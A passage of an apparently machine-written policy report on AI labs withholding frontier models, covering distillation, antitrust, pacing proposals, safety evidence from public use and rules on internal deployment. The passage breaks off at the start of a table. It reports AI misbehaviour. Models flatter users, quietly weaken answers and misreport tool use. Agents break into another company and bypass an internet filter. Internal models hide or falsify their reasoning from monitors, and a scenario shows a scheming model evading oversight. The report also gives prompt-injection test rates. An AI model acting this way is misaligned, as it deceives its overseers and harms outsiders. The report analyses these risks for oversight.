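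American policy focuses mainly on foreign competitors. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or companies it controls. An American company that distilled a competitor's model, as xAI did to some degree with OpenAI's, would fall outside this definition. Measures based on it would protect the American lead over China but not American laboratories from one another.

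A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo, the bills in Congress and the Forum's work as a coordinated new round of technology controls that shows American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Anthropic gave this reading some support when it used its February accusations to argue for chip export controls.

### Agreeing not to release

An agreement to withhold models would go much further than sharing defences. Just Security notes that a limited release may work only if all the American companies with comparable models take part. But an agreement between competitors to sell less could be illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn it without considering its justification. Even when courts weigh an agreement's benefits, arguments based on public safety have had little success.

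The game shows why agreements to withhold models are legally suspect. Joint withholding raises each company's payoff from 2 to 3, and some of that gain may come from customers having fewer products to choose from. An agreement that did protect the public would look much the same to outsiders.

A bill introduced on 23 July would permit some agreements of this kind. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, sponsored by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, covers sharing information, giving technical help and coordinating delays in developing or releasing AI. The cooperation would have to address a listed danger, such as weapons development, loss of control over AI, or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A bill that appears to be the House version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R.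 9914 (119th)* (2026).

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. That could be difficult for companies that withhold models partly to protect their profits. Courts could also stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks. A delay might increase them if it kept a model from the people who repair software as well as from attackers.

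No agreement between competitors to withhold a model has become public. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in separate decisions, OpenAI's after a request from the US government. Urwin (2026) suggested in April, in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, that AI companies' joint work against distillation could encourage more limited releases, but sharing information doesn't commit any company to limiting its releases.

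Companies can also withhold in parallel without an agreement. American courts don't treat similar conduct alone as illegal collusion, so a leader could announce that it is holding its model back and hope that others follow. They might not, and any that did could start selling at any time. The others would notice, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret.

The government can reduce both the legal risk and the problem of trust by asking each company separately for the same delay. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review before a frontier model's release. If every American developer took part and added the 30 days to its normal schedule, followers would have to wait a month longer for all frontier models from American developers. But companies already test models internally for months, so the review may overlap with that testing and delay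 nothing. Just Security notes that officials had considered 90 days, and that a company offering the longer period alone might fear falling behind.

Government involvement also risks favouritism. At the June hearing where Meserole testified, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that the order could give advanced security tools to companies in good standing with the administration while leaving others vulnerable. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

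### Proposals to limit development

Several proposals in 2026 concerned how fast companies build stronger models, not whether they sell them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. They asked for the option to slow down, which is easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown.

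Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can accept without slowing down or relying on its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The voluntary White House accord later that month also concerned internal controls and outside auditors.

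OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a slowdown in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that his essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to meet a set milestone. Altman endorsed the idea, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date.

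Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the test. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, $L$ was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear when $L$ reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be and didn't propose that range as the limit.

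Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule because each laboratory uses different data and a model's score depends on the test text. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage, so a company could stay within the limit and still pull ahead. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures with common standards for evaluation. Competitors would also need some way to check each other's figures, because a company can cross a development limit without releasing anything.

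Companies that jointly withhold finished models can keep improving them internally, so their lead may grow. If they instead agree to stop development at a common limit, they can still sell everything below it, and followers can keep learning from those models until they reach the limit too. If Chinese developers accepted the same limit, the American companies' lead would shrink, but nobody would overtake them by crossing it. If Chinese developers refused, the American companies would have to decide how much of their lead to give up for more time to work on safety.

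## What is learned about safety only when the public uses a model

A developer that keeps its best model internal, alone or together with its competitors, also gives up evidence about how safe the model is. Public use supplies several kinds:

- Rare failures turn up once people have used the model often enough.
- Unusual users ask for things the developer's staff never would.
- Determined strangers look for ways to misuse the model.
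- Long use reveals effects that build up over months, such as dependence on the model's advice.
- Independent researchers can check the developer's claims.

Some of this evidence matters less while the model stays internal. If outsiders can't use the model, the developer doesn't need to know how they would get past its safeguards, unless a release is planned for later. But a model that invents test results will also do so for the developer's own staff, who would benefit from whatever the public discovered.

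### Counting rare failures

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ uses without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer that sees no failures in $n$ independent uses can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

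Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million uses. The table shows what a developer can expect to learn about it from different amounts of use.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one | Highest plausible rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (internal) | 0.3 | 26% | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion (public) | 100 | almost 100% | 1 in 333 million |

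Internal uses also count for less than their number, because staff resemble one another and each person repeats similar tasks. A standard correction for repeated use by the same people is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of uses per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's uses are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If 3,000 staff use the model 1,000 times each and $\rho$ is 0.01, their 3 million uses are worth about 273,000 independent ones. The highest plausible rate then rises from one in a million to about one in 91,000. A billion uses by 100 million people, at ten each, would still be worth about 917 million.

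No formula can correct for people who are missing altogether. If a model gives dangerous advice only to teenagers who ask about dieting, a company with no teenage staff could use it a billion times and never find out. Public use is most valuable for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Developers can write tests for the groups and topics they do think of. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company tested Fable 5's answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders before releasing it, and found that some answers about suicide and self-harm had got worse.

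### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 the public found a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI's tests had missed. On 25 April the company finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users had complained widely and that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

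According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most of the company's tests, and a small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update.

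OpenAI made this mistake because it was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The rule of three doesn't explain the mistake, since the flattery was common enough for even a small group to encounter. A similar weakness affected the update's training, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

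A suitable test could therefore have caught the fault before release, and OpenAI promised to add one. It learned from the public's complaints what it should have been measuring. OpenAI also realised that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it could not have learned from engineers using the model at work.

### What outsiders could check

Outside researchers have since measured how common flattery is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

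In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who got a non-flattering version. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering models more and were more eager to use them again, which helps explain why OpenAI's trial looked so good.

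Seven of the 11 models were open-weight, so the researchers could have done much of this work without access to closed models. But they needed the other four, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to show that leading commercial models behave the same way. They also checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial products do. Each conversation lasted only eight turns, so the researchers couldn't measure the effects of months of flattery. That would require studying people who have used a model for months, and for a withheld model those are mostly its developer's staff.

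Researchers also need access to test a developer's security. The group that recovered hidden reasoning traces from models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do so only because it could send prompts to those models.

In the 319-page system card published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic revealed hidden limits that weakened the model's answers to people building frontier language models. Willison (2026) copied the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. In that wording, Anthropic listed methods such as altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, and estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

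Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, thought the policy showed Anthropic was "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. The company apologised the day after the release. On 11 June it revised the system card, which now describes a visible switch to an older model.

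Nobody discovered these limits by using Fable, so a developer could get the same criticism by publishing a system card for a model it doesn't offer to the public, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But the critics had a strong reason to read the card and complain, because they were about to lose a tool they wanted for their own work.

If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits, outsiders would have needed very wide access to find them. In a random sample of 200 organisations, the limits would have affected fewer than 0.2 on average. Even an affected user would have struggled to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

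### Staged release and outside evaluators

A developer can release a model to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with the GPT-4o update, but the trial failed because of what the company measured. A small group also uses the model less, so rare failures may not appear. If 1% of the billion uses in the earlier example take place in the first stage, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing the one-in-10-million failure before the wider release.

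Stages also have to last long enough to reveal effects that build up over months, and OpenAI's full rollout of the update took only two days. The company has since planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users give feedback before launch. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic and knowledgeable than the average user, so the phase will help less with finding failures that occur with unusual users.

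Outside evaluators can learn things ordinary customers can't. Anthropic lets some of them test versions of its models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. These tests show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But evaluators have limited time, and they usually test for dangers they already know about. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers found a way past some of its safeguards within three days of its launch.

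The security company Gray Swan tested Mythos 5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, but an attacker with 100 attempts had a 4.8% chance of success. Determined strangers can make far more than 100 attempts. Gray Swan also chose attacks that had already worked on several models, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would handle attacks designed specifically for it.

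A perfect score on a small test can also overstate a model's safety. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for prompt injection in 129 simulated web-browsing environments. Attackers succeeded in 71 of them without extra safeguards and in none with an updated set of safeguards. By the rule of three, attackers could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar environments. That estimate is optimistic because Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to failures on the same test.

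### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has found a way to use conversations with an existing public model to predict how a new one will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method:

1. Take a sample of recent conversations with the existing model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
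3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automatic graders to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, define the error of a forecast as

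$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{predicted rate}}{\text{actual rate}},\;\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{predicted rate}}\right)$$

so a forecast that is twice or half the actual rate has an error of 2. The median error was 1.5. The researchers also compared the method with the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses for testing, looking at cases where a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 such cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

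The results for GPT-5.4 are the most informative, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts did include an improvement to the method made after the model's release. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. Since a developer mainly needs warning of large changes, the method is more useful than the overall result suggests.

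The researchers' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

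Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each ordinary test.

The method can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss the one-in-10-million failure. It also generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how people change their behaviour as they get used to a new model.

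A developer that withholds its best model could still replay conversations from a weaker public one. But the more the withheld model can do, the less those conversations resemble what people would ask of it. The developer also can't complete the fifth step until it releases the model. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong only by releasing GPT-5.4 and counting how often the behavior occurred.

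Outsiders can do a rougher version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free use of ChatGPT and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones. But the method requires sending prompts to the model, and outsiders can't do that with a withheld model unless its developer lets them.

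### Monitoring internal use

A developer can also learn from its own staff's use of a model. Anthropic runs automatic monitoring over most of its internal traffic. The monitoring examines the model's reasoning as well as its answers, so it can catch faults a user would miss. In fewer than one in 10,000 of Mythos 5's responses, it found the model getting around a restriction or inventing information that mattered for security.

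OpenAI has also adapted its simulation to internal use. Its researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by staff, using another model to imitate the responses of software tools so that the model under test couldn't damage real systems. In the most realistic version, a model that tried to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer can therefore get a realistic preview of how a new model will behave with its engineers before giving it to them.

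But both methods cover only the work that staff do. OpenAI's worries about the GPT-4o update included mental health and emotional dependence, which seldom come up when engineers write code. Monitoring internal use is best for finding faults in a model that will stay internal, and is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe for the public.

### The price of learning from the public

A developer that releases a model to learn about its failures exposes people to those failures, such as the 100 in a billion uses in the earlier example. If users report a fraction $q$ of failures, the developer will receive its first report after an average of $1/q$ failures, including the one reported. If $q$ is 5%, that is 20 failures.

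Discovering mistakes through public use may be acceptable when they do little harm and the developer can fix them quickly. It is much harder to justify when a single failure could kill many people, because the developer would learn of the danger only after the deaths. Even a brief fault can affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company could restore the old model within days, but it couldn't undo decisions people had made on the flattering model's advice.

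Releasing a model to gather evidence also gives rivals its outputs. A developer needs about 30 million uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses. If distillers account for 1% of those uses, they collect 300,000 exchanges, twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The developer could keep out many distillers by admitting only people whose identity it has checked, but this would also exclude the determined strangers, and many of the unusual users, whose behaviour it wanted to learn about.

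Releasing a smaller model gives rivals less to copy, but the developer then learns about that model's failures, which may differ from those of the model it withholds. Anthropic gets more direct evidence by selling Fable 5, which shares its weights with the restricted Mythos 5. Public use of Fable can reveal faults in both, except on requests that Fable's classifiers block or pass to an older model. Those include requests about cybersecurity and biology, where mistakes about Mythos 5 could be most dangerous. On other requests, Anthropic learns from the same answers that a rival can buy and train on.

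## Who can check a model used only inside its company

A model that is unavailable to customers can still do harm, because its developer uses it. Keeping it internal also leaves the company as almost the only judge of whether it is safe to use.

### The case against internal-only models

The case rests on four premises:

1. Internal models do work with serious consequences.
2. They often have wider permissions and fewer safeguards than models on sale.
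3. Outsiders can't see what they do.
4. The company gains by pressing on.

If all four are true, a fault in an internal model can do more damage than the same fault in a public one, and people with no stake in the model are less likely to notice it.

There is good evidence that internal models do important work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's statements that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Internal use therefore shapes the models that the public gets later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rogue employee or model could corrupt the training data or tests for the next model, and that the damage could compound and be hard to detect.

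There is less evidence about permissions and safeguards. Stix and colleagues were largely guessing in 2025, but Anthropic has since confirmed a little. Delaney and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, versions of Mythos Preview without safeguards existed alongside the standard one, and the company used one in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology. That was a controlled test, so it doesn't show that staff use such versions for everyday work.

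Outsiders learn about a public model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not its developer wants them to. With an internal model, outsiders have none of these sources and depend on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where manufacturers must submit their trial plans to regulators before testing.

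The company has mixed incentives to check its own model. If the model speeds up research, every week of checks reduces the company's advantage. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have less reason to make an internal model safe and reliable, because no customers will judge it. The company still has good reason to fix faults that hurt its own staff, but less to gain from fixing those that mainly hurt outsiders, such as a tendency to break into other companies' computers to finish a task.

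### Losing control of automated research

Stix and colleagues are most worried about a company that uses a model to automate AI research. The model helps build a better one, which takes over the work and helps build the next. Each round leaves staff with less time to examine the new model and less understanding of how it was built.

To show how fast this could go, they assume that better methods normally let developers reach the same result with a third of the computing power each year. Efficiency then grows by a factor of $3^t$ in $t$ years. If automated research raises the yearly factor to 9, a normal year's progress takes

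$$9^t = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 0.5$$

years, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed, because two normal years also add up to a factor of 9. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly factor of 27 and would fit a year's progress into four months. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It doesn't model the experiments, which need chips however fast a model can think of them.

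The risk is greatest if the model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a model told to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training, so the developers give it more computing power and more independence. Then safety reviews and legal questions slow it down. When it quietly works around one of these obstacles, it gets better results, which training rewards. After enough rounds of this, the model routinely evades oversight while also helping to build the systems meant to catch it.

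When the story was written in April 2025, researchers had seen only clumsy scheming in controlled tests. The deception that OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra makes its early steps more plausible, but is not evidence that any model has lasting hidden goals.

### Concentrating power out of sight

A model that obeys its developer can also be dangerous if only a few people give it orders. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could make rapid progress through better software alone, without building the data centres that would alert outsiders. It might then have an AI workforce able to outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any field. In the worst case, a few executives could use that workforce to seize power from an elected government. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or tell others, but a coup that relied on AI would need far fewer.

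This scenario is very speculative. The company would still need electricity, chips and employees who keep quiet, and outsiders would notice once it began to use its power, though by then they might have little time to respond. The danger also grows if withholding the model slows rivals, because everyone else then goes longer without a comparable model to check the company's claims or defend against it.

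Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secretly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that secrecy leaves a small group of insiders to judge whether such a system is safe, without the outside experts who might catch their mistakes, and lets the same group decide how to use it. His objection is more to secrecy than to withholding a model from sale, since a company could refuse to sell a model and still tell outside experts what it can do and let them test it.

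### What unreleased models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, counts this among the industry's most shocking safety events and attributes it to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

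The attack supports the claim that internal models can do serious harm. Outsiders discovered it quickly, but only because it had a victim outside the company. If a model sabotaged its own developer's research, nobody outside could raise the alarm.

In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used software tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause shows that a company will sometimes delay its own work as a precaution. But OpenAI alone decided how much to pause and what would count as safe enough to restart.

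By November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. Mills reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some proposed reserving future models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new models at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

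According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so the article is weak evidence of how common these views are. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

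Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. As an example of restraint, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

Anthropic's reply addresses the problem the employees described. If a model deceives the people monitoring it, ending public releases prevents customers from misusing it, but the model keeps working on the company's own systems, where it may have its widest permissions. The company would still have to restrict what the model can do internally or stop using it.

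### What can be said for keeping a model internal

Far fewer people can misuse an internal model than a public one. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would try to cause a disaster with it. A public of 100 million would include 1,000 such people, while a staff of 3,000 would include 0.03 on average. Even if insiders were 1,000 times as likely to succeed because they faced no safeguards, the risk from staff would be only 3% of the risk from the public. The real figure is probably higher, since foreign governments and criminals would try to recruit insiders, but the advantage is large enough to remain even if these estimates are well off. It doesn't extend to harm that a model does on its own initiative.

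An internal model may also be easier to protect from theft. Delaney and colleagues think its weights are probably no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder. One likely reason is that the company can keep fewer copies on fewer machines. But Kwon and Casper note that a model that automates research may be a more valuable target than any model on sale. The strictest protections, such as computers with no internet connection, also slow down the work that makes the model valuable, so a company racing its rivals has a reason to skip them.

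Regulators can also oversee a model before its release. They could start when a company trains a model above a certain size or starts relying on one for important work. A developer could then keep its model from rivals and still have to answer to regulators. How well this works depends on what the law covers.

### What California requires

The clearest American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers developers as soon as they start training a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

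Several of these duties concern internal use:

- The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it secures unreleased weights.
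- The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

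The law separately requires a company to publish a report on each new model it "deploys", which means making the model available to a third party. Giving a model to a few chosen customers normally counts as deployment. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish the report.

Kwon and Casper identify two main weaknesses in the rules for internal use. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company can argue that its staff are still only experimenting. Officials also receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries.

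SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the definition's four parts require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. The remaining part applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for tests designed to draw out such behaviour, which might not apply here because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. But the company could argue that the agents hadn't deceived it, or that the risk hadn't risen enough. So SB 53 may not require a developer to report that its agents have broken into another company.

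The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain a months-long lead, although the bad publicity might.

Officials can't see inside the companies, so they rely heavily on employees to report problems. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Another engineer who notices a model hiding its work can still report a violation under an older California law, but has less certain protection for reporting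 a danger that breaks no rule.

### New York, the EU and Congress

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

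Kwon and Casper list several differences in New York's act. Large developers must register with the state, renew every two years, and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. But the act has no whistleblower protection, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have. A new state office can write detailed rules, so it may be able to define "extensive" internal use.

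The EU's AI Act covers internal models less directly. Its rules for AI systems apply when a company puts a system into service, including "for own use". Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply when a company places a model on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, if a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

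Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in regular use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think the exemption would protect a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model. Both readings are untested, and they concern use within the EU, while American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with internal use more explicitly. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must describe how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. They must also guard against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company. But a signatory must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model,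 Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which many internal models would count as on the market and would presumably need the detailed report too.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in Congress, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the model existed. The bill would enforce these demands by banning the release of any model whose developer hasn't complied, which wouldn't hurt a company that intends to keep the model internal.

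All these rules also work poorly for models that change constantly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company has nothing to disclose if it judged each change minor. Quarterly reports help only partly. If automated research doubled the speed of progress, a company would make six months of normal progress in the three months between reports.

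Regulators could instead base a company's duties on how it uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model or gives it access to sensitive systems. They could also make the duties apply once a company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. That would be easier to verify but might not track the risk closely. Kwon and Casper also suggest permanent records that officials could inspect. Companies have legitimate worries about trade secrets, but banks and drug makers already give regulators confidential information.

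### Checks that companies accept voluntarily

Outsiders have examined some internal models with the companies' consent. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission, but couldn't have made themselves very hard to stop.

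The companies gave METR unusually good access, including the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. But they could remove confidential details about themselves, and METR mentioned these cuts only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its main findings. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage.

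The most serious limitation is that any company could have left the project without METR revealing it. A company whose models did badly could easily have withdrawn, so the four that stayed may not be typical of the industry.

Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model as it changes instead of examining it once. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. METR had already done something similar at Anthropic, where a staff member arranged for METR to test the company's monitoring of internal agents by trying to defeat it. Embedded evaluators could have noticed a problem like the one in July before a victim did. But without a legal right to be there, they see only what the company chooses to show them and can stay only as long as it allows.

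Stix and colleagues recommend that each company also set up a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a team to monitor it. These people would know more than any outside inspector, but would presumably answer to the executives who want the models used. The voluntary White House accord provides for a board committee and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they too will have a reason to be lenient.

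METR wants regular outside assessments throughout the industry and clearer standards for what companies disclose. One useful standard would let evaluators announce when a company withdraws, so that companies could still refuse to take part, but not in secret.

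## What the public and governments know when the best models stay inside

Most people learn what AI can do by using it or by hearing from someone who has. When a company keeps its best model internal, they learn what it can do later, and mostly from the company. The visibility gap is the time between when a capability first exists inside a company and when outsiders can observe it.

The length of the gap depends on whether outsiders get a claim, a demonstration or access. A company makes a claim when it announces that its model can do something. It gives a demonstration when it publishes work by the model that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. It gives access when it lets outsiders set the model their own tasks. A demonstration shows that the model succeeded at least once, on a task the company chose to publicise. Outsiders need access to find out how often the model fails,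 what an answer costs and what else it can do.

### The gap in five cases

The table gives the date of each stage for five models. Dates in the second column are approximate because a model may have a capability before anyone tests for it.

| Model | First known inside the company | Claim | Demonstration | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model of 2025 | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | None planned for months |
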